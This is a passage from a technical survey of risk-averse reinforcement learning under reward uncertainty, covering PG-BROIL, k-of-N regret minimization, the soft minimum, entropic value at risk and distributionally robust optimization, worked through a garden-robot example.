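The linear program for CVaR requires a list of every state and the exact probability of every transition. Neither is available for a robot arm, because its joint angles vary continuously and its designer can run it but can't specify exactly where each movement will lead. Javed and colleagues replaced the linear program with PG-BROIL, a policy gradient method that trains a policy by trial and error to maximize the same blend of mean and CVaR. An older method, k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization, still requires a list of states, but it can draw new reward functions at every iteration from a large collection of neural networks.

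### Weighting the policy gradient toward the tail

In a policy gradient method, the policy is usually a neural network that gives the probability of each action. The agent runs the policy, records a batch of trajectories (rollouts), and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. The agent then changes the network's parameters to make actions with positive advantages more likely, and repeats this with new rollouts.

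PG-BROIL changes how the agent calculates the advantages. Each update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of rollouts.
2. Add up the rewards along every rollout under each sampled reward function rᵢ, and average over the rollouts to estimate the policy's return vᵢ.
3. Find the threshold σ that maximizes the formula for CVaR.
4. Combine the advantages under the different reward functions, with extra weight on those for which vᵢ is at or below σ.
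5. Adjust the policy using the combined advantages.

The search for σ is quick. For a fixed policy, the CVaR formula is a series of straight lines that meet at the values vᵢ, so its maximum is at one of them and the agent can try each in turn. If Aᵢ is an action's advantage under rᵢ, the combined advantage is

Σᵢ pᵢ · Aᵢ · [λ + ((1 − λ)/q) · tailᵢ],

where tailᵢ is 1 if vᵢ ≤ σ and 0 otherwise. Scoring each rollout under every reward function takes more computation, but it requires no extra rollouts, which are often the most expensive part of reinforcement learning.

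Suppose the garden robot currently takes each of its three routes with probability one third. Its return is −11.3 under function 1, 3.7 under function 2 and 9 under the others. At q = 0.2, the thresholds 3.7 and 9 tie. If we use 3.7, the tail contains functions 1 and 2, and the combined advantages are as follows.

| Blending weight λ | Shortcut | Verge | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean only) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.4 |
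| 0.5 | −7.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 0 (CVaR only) | −15.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 |

With λ = 1, the update makes the shortcut more likely. With either of the lower values, it makes the shortcut less likely and favours the detour most.

The formula is wrong when only part of the probability at the threshold belongs in the tail, because it counts all of that probability. At q = 0.3, σ is 9 and all ten reward functions give returns at or below it. The tail term is then the ordinary mean update multiplied by 1/0.3, so the robot moves toward the shortcut even at λ = 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev's correction for finite lists works here too. The error is small when the agent has many samples with different returns, but it can matter when there are only a few.

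### Three tasks with a given distribution of rewards

Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a distribution over reward functions directly, without demonstrations. In a navigation task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, and its reward at each step decreases with its distance from the goal. Entering a grey region on the way changes the reward by −500 with probability 0.05, by −40 with probability 0.05, by 0 with probability 0.2, by +40 with probability 0.3 and by +50 with probability 0.4. The mean change is +5, so an agent that maximizes the average reward should go through the region.

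At high values of λ the robot cut straight across the grey region. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values it took a longer path almost entirely outside it. In a second task, a cart balances a pole on a track where one side is better on average but the centre is safest. Lower values of λ again gave a higher CVaR and a lower mean. In the third task, a robot arm reaches for a target near a region that carries a bonus with probability 0.8 and a penalty with probability 0.1. The arm entered the region in fewer episodes as λ fell.

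All three tasks only test the mean against the worst case. In the navigation task, q was 0.04, less than the probability of the −500 penalty, so CVaR was the return under the reward function with that penalty. The cart task had seven equally likely reward functions and q = 0.05, so the tail contained only the worst one. The arm task's q of 0.1 also covered only the function with the penalty. The results don't show how well the method handles a tail that contains several conflicting reward functions.

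Training also became unstable when λ was close to 0. In the navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on the mean, CVaR or both, and better on neither. Javed and colleagues suspected that the abrupt cut-off at the threshold was the cause, since a small change in the policy can move a reward function into or out of the tail. However, they got similar results with the soft minimum, which has no cut-off. The more basic problem may be that the agent is learning from very few reward functions.

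### Learning from a few ranked demonstrations

In the remaining experiments, the agent used Bayesian reward extrapolation to infer its reward functions from ranked demonstrations. TrashBot is a simulated robot that should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. It saw three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair marked. Its candidate rewards were weighted sums of three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up trash. In the Reacher task, the arm saw five ranked pairs of demonstrations, none of which entered the uncertain region. Javed and colleagues then trained and tested it with the target in random positions, so the region was sometimes in the way.

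The experiments compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, and risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) adds a CVaR term to reduce the risk of unusually bad trajectories. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses the single most likely reward function. The last method maximizes the mean return over the same kind of posterior that PG-BROIL uses.

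| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

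In the Atari game Boxing, where the score is hits landed minus hits taken, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 after three ranked comparisons. No other method averaged more than 1.7. The mean reward function gave a high weight to hitting the opponent and did not account for the risk of being hit, while PG-BROIL optimized for both landing hits and avoiding them.

The TrashBot result is the least clear evidence for caution. The mean reward function gave about equal weight to picking up trash and being in the white area. A robot can do both at once, so the best policy under that function would collect as much trash as possible. If the policy trained on it collected only 1.6 pieces, the training probably settled on the easy reward for staying in the white area. PG-BROIL's tail included reward functions that gave no credit for staying there, which may have made it easier to learn to collect trash. An appendix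 table for the same number of training steps also lists 2.0 steps in the grey area for PG-BROIL instead of 0.1, although it still collects 9.2 pieces.

Reacher is a better test of the criterion, because the mean policy reached the target nearly as often and still spent eight times as many steps in the uncertain region. But the region's positive mean weight, which led the arm into it, may have come from sampling error. The demonstrations contained no information about the region, and its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the samples, so with a symmetric prior its true posterior mean would be about zero. Javed and colleagues reduced their Markov chain to 20 samples, which leaves two in the tail for Reacher and Boxing (q = 0.1) and one for TrashBot (q = 0.05).

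The reported figures are for λ = 0.8 in TrashBot, 0.15 in Reacher and 0.3 in Boxing. Javed and colleagues state that the TrashBot and Boxing values were the best of those they tried, but they don't explain the choice for Reacher. Picking the best value after the fact favours PG-BROIL, since a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't make the same comparison. The three values are also so far apart that none is an obvious default for a new task.

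### Samples that CVaR gradients waste

Agents trained with CVaR gradients have a reputation for learning slowly, which comes mostly from work on randomness in the environment. Luo and Delage (2026) describe three reasons in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. First, an agent that records 20 trajectories and uses q = 0.1 learns only from the worst two. Second, those two are its failures, so it gets no direct signal from its successes, a problem earlier researchers named "blindness to success". Third, if all the trajectories in the tail have the same return, each one's distance from the threshold is zero, so the update is zero too.

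Several recent methods let the agent learn from the whole batch. Return capping, from 2025, lowers any trajectory's return that is above the threshold to the threshold, then divides the capped return among the steps so that ordinary reinforcement learning can use it. Luo and Delage add a second gradient meant to raise the individual percentiles within the tail. The objective stays the same because CVaR is the average of those percentiles, and a step-by-step learning rule for percentiles can use every trajectory.

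Luo and Delage tested the combination in a maze whose shortest route crosses a cell with a random reward (mean −1, standard deviation 30). At q = 0.1, the plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. The combined method quickly settled on the safe route in all ten training runs, while return capping reached high returns but didn't settle on that route in every run. Luo and Delage have not proved that their percentile rule converges from an arbitrary starting point.

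PG-BROIL avoids the first of the three problems because its tail consists of reward functions. It scores every rollout under each reward function, so it discards none. It can still suffer a form of blindness to success at λ = 0, where the agent ignores all reward functions outside the tail. If the worst function gives the same reward to everything the agent currently does, the tail term provides no direction for improvement, even if other functions would. A little weight on the mean restores that information, which may be part of why λ = 0.2 trained better than λ = 0. An agent guarding against bad luck and a wrong reward function together would have to look for the worst combinations of trajectory and reward function, and would then waste trajectories as well.

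### The k worst of N reward functions

Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, proposed the k-of-N criterion, which includes the sampling in its definition. A policy's score is the expected average of its k lowest returns under N reward functions drawn at random from the posterior. With k = N the score is the mean return, and with k = 1 it approaches the worst case as N grows.

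The score is a weighted average of all the policy's percentiles. The weight on percentile η is proportional to 1 − I(η; k, N − k), where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. For k = 1 this is (1 − η)ᴺ⁻¹, which falls smoothly from the worst return to the best. As k and N increase with k/N fixed at q, the weights approach those of CVaR at q, which are equal inside the tail and zero outside it.

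| Criterion | Shortcut | Verge | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | −11.3 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 10-of-50 | −17.6 | 3.0 | 5 |
| CVaR, q = 0.2 | −19 | 2.5 | 5 |

The 1-of-5 score is milder because five draws often miss function 1. Chen and Bowling found a similar difference in a small simulation of insulin treatment, where both the transitions and the rewards were uncertain. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth of cases but gave up more in the others.

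To find the best policy, they treat the problem as a game. Chance draws N reward functions, an opponent keeps the k that are worst for the agent, and the agent has to choose its policy without seeing any of them. The agent's best strategy in this game is the policy with the highest k-of-N score. Counterfactual regret minimization, a method for solving large games with hidden information, approximates it as follows:

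1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Calculate the current policy's return under each, and keep the k worst.
3. In every state, calculate how much better or worse each action would have been than the current policy, using the average of those k reward functions.
4. Add these differences to a running total for each action, called its regret.
5. Choose actions from now on with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets, and start again with a new draw.

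Chen and Bowling pick one of the k worst at random in step 3, while later work uses the average of the k worst. Chen and Bowling also prove that efficient approximation is possible for a wide class of criteria whose weights are smooth enough and give no percentile more weight than a lower one. The percentile criterion doesn't qualify, because it puts all its weight on one percentile and none on those below it.

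### Learning to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues used this algorithm to test whether an agent can find cautious actions that nobody has marked as safe. They trained 2,000 neural networks on images of handwritten digits. An agent earned 1 point for choosing the action that matched the digit and nothing for a wrong answer. An eleventh action, representing a request for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent images of clothing and letters. Each run had 100 iterations, so at N = 20 it used every network once.

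The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 29% of the clothing images when it had to find one policy for all of them together, and on 89% when the algorithm ran separately for each image. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2%.

The gap arises because the agent can take the worst case over all images together or over each image separately. Suppose one network predicts that the agent's guess will earn 1 on the first image and 0 on the second, and another network predicts the reverse. Guessing on both images earns an average of 0.5 under either network, which is more than the 0.25 from asking for help. If the agent considers each image separately, its guess earns 0 under whichever network is worse for that image, so it asks for help both times. The stepwise minimum in Lavaland was more pessimistic than the minimum over a whole trajectory for the same reason. The policy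 for all images suits someone who cares about the total over many decisions, while someone for whom a single image is crucial may prefer the separate policies.

On images of letters, the 1-of-20 agent with a separate policy for each image asked for help 68% of the time. The letters it answered instead were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o, s and z. In another version, help was available only when the image carried a signal. The cautious agents often chose help for clothing when the signal was present. They never chose it when the signal was absent, but doing so would have lost them points.

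This kind of caution depends on the networks giving similar reward estimates for the safe action. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, the agents with a lower k/N were no more cautious than the others, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help always earns about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, these agents were more cautious again, but they also did worse on ordinary digits. With separate policies, the 1-of-20 agent labelled 88.8% of ordinary digits correctly and asked for help on 9.1%, compared with 98.7% and 0.1% for the 10-of-10 agent, which maximizes the mean.

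The last experiment is a small driving game on a grid, with a two-lane road and a ditch on either side. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch space and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then put them on the road. Agents that maximized the mean almost always drove at full speed. With N = 20 and lower values of k, the agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and were moving more slowly when they hit one. Some of the networks had learned to apply the penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road as well as in the ditch, and these were among the worst cases that the cautious agents tried to improve.

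The comparison isolates the effect of caution better than Lavaland did, because the agents used the same ensemble and differed only in k. It doesn't show whether the benefits of caution outweighed its drawbacks, since the new situations had no true reward function to score the agents against. In the published version, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2025) call their assessment qualitative and define caution as aversion to the uncertainty that remains after an agent has repeatedly experienced its environment.

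They also extended the convergence proof to tasks with no fixed end, such as the driving game, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for the experiment. After 100 iterations with five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the error is about 45 times the largest possible reward, while returns on the scale they use can't differ by more than twice that reward. The practical evidence for convergence is that performance levelled off early and varied little between runs.

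Training the ensemble of 2,000 networks for the driving game took about 833 processor-hours, while 100 iterations of the algorithm took three minutes. The algorithm would take a larger share of the time in larger environments, because it stores a table with an entry for every state and has to evaluate the policy exactly under all N reward functions at each iteration. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a neural network, as other researchers have done when using the same algorithm for games.

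## The soft minimum and the entropic risk measure

The soft minimum replaces CVaR's cut-off with an exponential, which makes low returns count far more than high ones. If a policy returns vᵢ under a candidate with posterior probability pᵢ, its soft minimum is

S = −τ log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−vᵢ/τ).

The temperature τ is in the same units as the returns, and a lower τ means more caution. Financial mathematicians call S the entropic risk measure and usually write it for losses, with a risk-aversion parameter equal to 1/τ. S is also the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility function, as Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) explain in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*. An agent with that utility function would be indifferent between a sure return of S and the uncertain return.

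Each vᵢ is already an average over chance events, so the exponential acts only on uncertainty about the reward function. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts this with applying the utility function to the outcome of each run. For the garden robot, applying it to each run would also guard against skids.

### From the minimum to the mean

To find the limit at low temperatures, we can factor out the lowest return m, which has probability p_m:

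S = m − τ log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−(vᵢ − m)/τ).

Every exponential in this sum is at most 1, and the one for the lowest return equals 1, so the sum lies between p_m and 1. S therefore lies between m and m + τ log(1/p_m), so it approaches m as τ falls to 0. As the temperature τ rises, exp(−vᵢ/τ) gets close to 1 − vᵢ/τ, so S approaches the mean.

| Temperature τ | Shortcut | Verge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
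| 1 | −37.7 | 3.2 | 5 | Detour |
| 10 | −17.5 | 6.6 | 5 | Verge |
| 100 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 5 | Verge |
| 1000 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 5 | Shortcut |

If the robot has to pick a single route, it takes the detour when τ is below about 2.15, the verge when τ is between about 2.15 and 270, and the shortcut when τ is higher.

The upper limit on S also implies that a candidate with probability p, however small, starts to dominate once its return is more than about τ log(1/p) below the others. The eleventh reward function from the discussion of the worst case had a probability of one in a million and lowered the detour's return from 5 to 0. At τ = 1 it lowers the detour's soft minimum by less than 0.001, because the drop of 5 is well below log(1,000,000), which is 13.8. If the detour returned −1,000 under that function, its soft minimum would be −986, while its CVaR at q = 0.1 would fall by only 0.01.

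### The dual form

The soft minimum is also the solution to a problem in which an imaginary adversary replaces the posterior P with a less favourable distribution Q, and pays for the change. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The adversary's problem is

S = min over Q of [Σᵢ qᵢ vᵢ + τ KL(Q‖P)].

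To solve it, we set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero, with a multiplier ν for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives vᵢ + τ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + τ − ν = 0, and so

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−vᵢ/τ) / C, where C = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−vⱼ/τ).

These are the tilted weights, for which log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −vᵢ/τ − log C. When we substitute this into the adversary's objective, the returns cancel and leave −τ log C, which is the soft minimum.

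For the shortcut at τ = 10, the adversary raises the probability of function 1 from 0.1 to 0.95. The average return under the tilted weights is −37.5 and the penalty for changing the probabilities is 20.1, for a total of −17.5. At τ = 1000, the penalty is so large that the adversary raises the probability of function 1 only to 0.105.

A different rule with a similar name keeps the tilted average but leaves out the penalty for tilting the weights. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) lists it as one way to smooth the minimum over several objectives. At τ = 10, it would give the shortcut a score of −37.5. This rule's score can fall when a return rises, whereas the soft minimum never does. For example, if the shortcut's return under its eight best functions rose from 14 to 15, weight would shift from those functions to function 1, and the score would fall.

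The tilted weights also appear in the policy gradient. In an appendix, Javed and colleagues replace the tail term of PG-BROIL with them, so the combined advantage of an action becomes

Σᵢ pᵢ · Aᵢ · [λ + (1 − λ) exp(−vᵢ/τ)/C].

Suppose the robot again takes each route with probability one third, with λ = 0 and τ = 10. The combined advantages are −10.5 for the shortcut, 5.0 for the verge and 5.5 for the detour. As the robot takes the shortcut less often, its return under function 1 improves and the weight on function 1 falls smoothly, whereas CVaR's weights can jump when a function enters or leaves the tail. Later updates favour the verge, which is the best policy at this temperature.

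Javed and colleagues' results with this version differed from their CVaR results only in details. In the navigation task, the most cautious policies crossed the edge of the grey region, which the CVaR policies had avoided. TrashBot did best at λ = 0.7 instead of 0.8.

### The variance shortcut

Researchers often replace the soft minimum with the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The logarithm of the average of exp(tv) expands as κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + …, where the coefficients are the cumulants of the returns. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures asymmetry. Setting t = −1/τ and multiplying by −τ gives

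S = mean − variance/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − κ₄/(24τ³) + …

The cumulants of a normal distribution beyond the variance are all zero, so for normally distributed returns the soft minimum is exactly mean − variance/(2τ). With a joint normal posterior over rewards, the agent can find the best policy by maximizing u · r̄ − uᵀKu/(2τ) over the visit counts u. This is a convex quadratic program with the same mean rewards r̄ and covariance matrix K as the percentile program.

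The garden returns are far from normal, and the approximation fails for the shortcut, which has a variance of 262.

| Temperature τ | Shortcut, exact | Shortcut, mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −37.7 | −123.8 |
| 10 | −17.5 | −5.7 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 1000 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

When τ is below about 2.8, the variance formula gives the shortcut a score lower than −40, its worst return under any candidate. An adversary who can only reweight the ten candidates could not bring the average below −40. At τ = 1, the robot would prefer a route that returned −50 under every candidate, although the shortcut is better under all ten.

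*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out this flaw in the context of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to fine-tune language models on human preferences. Its example is an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which rate a response highly while two flag it, and it describes the variance formula as too pessimistic at low temperatures. In the garden, the formula is too optimistic at every temperature above about 3.3, because it ignores the shortcut's long lower tail. Adding a few more terms doesn't fix this. At τ = 10, the first four terms add up to −35.6, which is further from the exact value than the sum of the first two.

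### Differences from CVaR

The policy chosen by the soft minimum, unlike the one chosen by CVaR, depends on the units of reward, because multiplying every return by a number has the same effect on the choice as dividing the temperature by that number. At τ = 10 the robot takes the verge. If the designer changes the units so that every return is ten times as large but leaves τ at 10, the robot takes the detour. Javed and colleagues used a temperature of 1000 for the cart and 1 for TrashBot, so a temperature that suits one task is little help in choosing one for another.

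The number of crossings matters for the same reason. If the robot must choose one route for ten crossings and cares about the total, the same reward function applies every time, so all its returns are ten times as large, and at τ = 10 it switches from the verge to the detour. If the uncertainty came from independent accidents instead, the soft minimum of the total would be ten times that of one crossing, and the choice would stay the same. Under the soft minimum, risk can grow faster than the size of the position, which Sadana and colleagues describe as an advantage over coherent measures such as CVaR. This property suits an owner if ten times the damage is more than ten times as bad for her.

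At low temperatures, high returns have very little effect on the soft minimum, though every return has some. At τ = 1, raising the shortcut's best return from 14 to 140 does not visibly change its score of −37.7.

The soft minimum also favours randomized policies more than CVaR does. In the original garden, mixing routes never improved the tail average. With the soft minimum at τ = 1, the best policy takes the verge in 24% of crossings and the detour in the rest. It scores 5.25, compared with 5 for the detour alone. A small chance of taking the verge raises the mean in proportion to that chance, but the penalty for variation grows only with the square of the chance. The best policy is therefore never the detour alone at any temperature above zero.

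The soft minimum depends on the units of reward, but it gives consistent decisions over time. Under CVaR, a plan can score lower than waiting at first, then higher once we learn which half of the candidate reward functions contains the true one, whichever half that is. This can't happen with the soft minimum at a fixed temperature, because the overall score is the soft minimum of the scores for the two halves, so a plan that scores higher than waiting in both halves also scores higher overall.

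That property lets an agent plan backwards from the last step when the risk comes from the environment. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) use it in *RASR*, which covers both chance and uncertainty about the transition model. Their optimal policies are deterministic but change over time, even in tasks that never end, because discounting shrinks later rewards and the soft minimum at a fixed temperature is less risk-averse when returns are smaller. Their method doesn't carry over directly to a fixed but unknown reward function, which makes the uncertain rewards at different steps depend on each other. In a small problem, the agent can instead choose the visit counts that maximize the soft minimum, which is a convex problem but no longer a linear program.

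### Estimating it from samples

Some implementations sum the exponentials instead of averaging them. With N equally likely samples, this lowers every policy's score by τ log N. The ranking of policies stays the same if all the scores use the same N, but the scores are no longer certainty equivalents. In the garden example with τ = 10, the shift is 23, so the detour scores −18 although it returns 5 under every reward function. A robot that compared this score with a fixed value of 0 for waiting at the gate would choose to wait. The score also keeps falling as the agent draws more samples, and as τ increases it falls without limit instead of approaching the mean.

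Even with the average, the estimate tends to be too high. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected estimate of S is at least the true value. In the garden, the shortcut looks harmless in any sample that misses function 1. With ten random draws, the expected estimate for the shortcut at τ = 1 is −22.3, while the true value is −37.7. At τ = 100 the error is about 0.2.

Sadana and colleagues show the effect for an insurer who estimates the risk of a policy from past losses. They simulated between 50 and 500 losses from a gamma distribution and repeated each test 10,000 times. Highly risk-averse insurers clearly underestimated the risk even with 500 losses. The gamma distribution has fairly thin tails, but the exponential of a thin-tailed loss can have fat tails, so a few rare values determine the average. Resampling the data doesn't remove the error, because extreme losses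 missing from the data are also missing from the resamples. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a mixture of normal distributions to the data, with special attention to the tail. They simulate new data from the mixture to measure the bias, then subtract that bias from the risk estimate.

For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as the default. They argue that a small sample is not enough to estimate the higher cumulants, since even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71% with five reward models. The formula is also unbiased if the returns are normal. But the direct estimate doesn't require estimating each cumulant separately, and it always lies between the lowest sampled return and the sample mean, whereas the variance formula can fall below the lowest sampled return. With a sample of ten that matches the garden posterior exactly, the formula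 gives the shortcut −138 at τ = 1. It is a reasonable default only when the temperature is high enough for the correction to be small, or when there is independent evidence that the returns are roughly normal.

### Entropic value at risk

A designer who would rather set a tail fraction than a temperature can use entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced. In terms of returns, it is

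EVaR = max over τ > 0 of [S(τ) + τ log q],

where S(τ) is the soft minimum at temperature τ. The formula chooses the temperature itself, separately for each policy, and that temperature scales with the returns. The choice among policies therefore no longer depends on the units. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, gives the equivalent adversarial form. EVaR is the lowest average return under any distribution Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/q). The adversary now has a fixed budget instead of paying a price. EVaR equals the mean at q = 1, approaches the worst case as q approaches 0, and is coherent.

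EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same q. CVaR is the lowest average return the adversary can produce by multiplying each candidate's probability by at most 1/q. Any such change has a divergence of at most log(1/q), so EVaR's adversary can make it too, along with other changes that CVaR doesn't allow.

| Tail fraction q | Shortcut, CVaR | Shortcut, EVaR | Verge, CVaR | Verge, EVaR | Detour, both |
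|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −40 | −40 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | −19 | −33.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −17.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 5 |

At q = 0.5, the adversary behind CVaR can raise the probability of function 1 to at most 0.2, while the one behind EVaR can raise it to 0.57. EVaR favours the detour up to about q = 0.78 and the shortcut only above 0.999. For CVaR, these thresholds are 0.37 and 0.92. A designer who takes a value of q from work on CVaR and uses it with EVaR will get a much more cautious robot.

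### Soft maximin for several objectives

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) applies similar formulas to agents with several objectives, such as finishing a task and avoiding side effects. All the objectives matter at once, so there is no posterior over them. The agent looks for a compromise that doesn't do very badly on any objective.

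Smith and colleagues' exponential loss aversion (ELA) rule adds up 1 − exp(−xᵢ) over the objectives, where xᵢ is the value of objective i. It ranks options exactly as the soft minimum does at τ = 1 with equal weights. No term can exceed 1, so the rule barely responds to further gains in an objective that is already going well. They therefore propose another rule, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), which keeps the exponential for negative values but uses log(xᵢ + 1) for positive ones. They tested it by adding gold, which never ran down, to a foraging task where the agent already had to balance food and drink. An agent using SFELLA collected more gold than one using an earlier, purely exponential rule, with little loss in the other resources.

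They also tested the rules in four small grid worlds where the quickest solution can cause damage. The scores below are averages during learning, on a measure that the agents didn't see. The threshold rule secures a set level of safety before it pursues the task.

| Grid world | Plain sum | ELA | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 16.4 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
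| Doors | −0.5 | −9.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box) | −15.0 | 5.3 | −10.3 | 10.8 |

ELA, the rule most similar to the soft minimum, beat the plain sum in two worlds and did much worse in the other two. Part of the problem may be the units, because these rules fix the temperature at 1 regardless of the size of the rewards. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect penalties in Sokoban by 10, SFELLA's score rose from −10.3 to 10.9, but multiplying them by 100 gave a score of only 3.8. SFELLA also depends on where the designer puts zero, because its formula changes there. Adding the same constant to every objective doesn't affect the ranking under ELA.

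### The same formula with the opposite sign

The soft minimum has an optimistic counterpart, which Hahami and colleagues derive for language models by treating the choice of a policy as inference. Fine-tuning usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is its reward.

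This has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model plays the part of the prior, and exp(r/β) plays the part of the probability that the response is "optimal", once the rewards have a maximum of zero. If the reward is uncertain, it seems natural to average that probability over the posterior for r. The resulting policy is the same as if each response had a known reward of

β log E[exp(r/β)].

This is the soft minimum with both signs reversed. By Jensen's inequality it is at least the mean, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive.

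The calculation is optimistic because conditioning on a choice being optimal counts as evidence for reward functions under which it is good. At a temperature of 10, this conditioning lowers the probability of function 1 for the shortcut from 0.1 to about 0.0005. The shortcut's value becomes 12.1, so the robot would choose it over a route with a sure return of 10, although the shortcut's mean return is 7.4. Being Bayesian about the reward therefore doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. With an uncertain reward, this kind of inference produces an agent that favors choices to which its reward models give different values, and those are the choices where the models are easiest to exploit.

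Optimism can be useful if the agent sees the true reward after it acts, because it can then correct a bad guess. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses the same formula to make an agent explore parts of its environment that it knows little about. The garden robot can't see the true reward, because crossing the plants doesn't reveal how much the owner minded.

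The exponential is also a doubtful model of optimality. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) argues that it ignores epistemic uncertainty and can produce arbitrarily poor posteriors. Averaging over uncertain rewards, as Hahami and colleagues do, restores the uncertainty but keeps the exponential. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) tested an exploration rule based on that exponential in 1,000 simulated runs per setting. In every setting, the rule did substantially worse than a policy that never explored. Its exploration bonus depended only on total uncertainty, so it couldn't distinguish rewards that had drifted, which are worth checking again, from noisy observations.

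Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic sign against reward hacking. For simplicity, they set its temperature equal to β, though they acknowledge that the two have different purposes and need not be equal. When they are equal, a designer who raises β to keep the model closer to its starting point must also accept a smaller penalty for uncertain rewards. Hahami and colleagues also apply the formula to each response separately. Like the stepwise minimum in Lavaland, this is at least as pessimistic as one soft minimum over the return of the whole policy, because the adversary can choose a different tilt for every response.

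## Allowing for errors in the posterior: distributionally robust optimization

Value at risk, CVaR and the soft minimum all take the posterior's probabilities as given, such as the 0.1 that the garden robot assigns to function 1. That figure depends on a prior, a model of how the owner chooses and a limited number of samples, so it could be wrong. After the robot had seen the owner take the detour once, changing her assumed reliability β from 0.1 to 1 more than doubled the probability of function 1. Searching for the best policy makes the effect of such errors worse, because the policy that looks best is often one whose return the posterior overstates. In *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) note that this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, leads to overly optimistic decisions even when the estimates are unbiased.

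Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single posterior with a set U of distributions, called the ambiguity set. It chooses the policy whose expected return is highest under the least favourable member:

max over policies of min over Q in U of Σᵢ qᵢ · return(policy, rᵢ).

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) describes two common ways to build the set of distributions. The designer can include every distribution that meets certain conditions, such as having a known mean, or every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. The natural reference for an agent with a posterior is that posterior.

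### Changing the probabilities of known candidates

CVaR is already a case of DRO. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution in which no candidate's probability exceeds its posterior probability divided by q:

U = {Q : qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/q for every i}.

An imaginary adversary lowers the average as far as possible by raising the probability of the worst candidate to this limit, then that of the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. At q = 0.2 the limit for each garden candidate is 0.5, so for the shortcut, functions 1 and 2 get 0.5 each. The average is then −19, which is the CVaR.

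So q can also express how much the robot distrusts its posterior. If the robot wants to maximize the mean but suspects that its posterior understates some probabilities by a factor of up to two, it should use CVaR at q = 0.5, which selects the verge. The adversary's distribution for the verge gives functions 1 and 2 a probability of 0.2 each. Under that distribution the shortcut, verge and detour average 0.8, 5.8 and 5, so an expected-value maximizer with those beliefs would also choose the verge.

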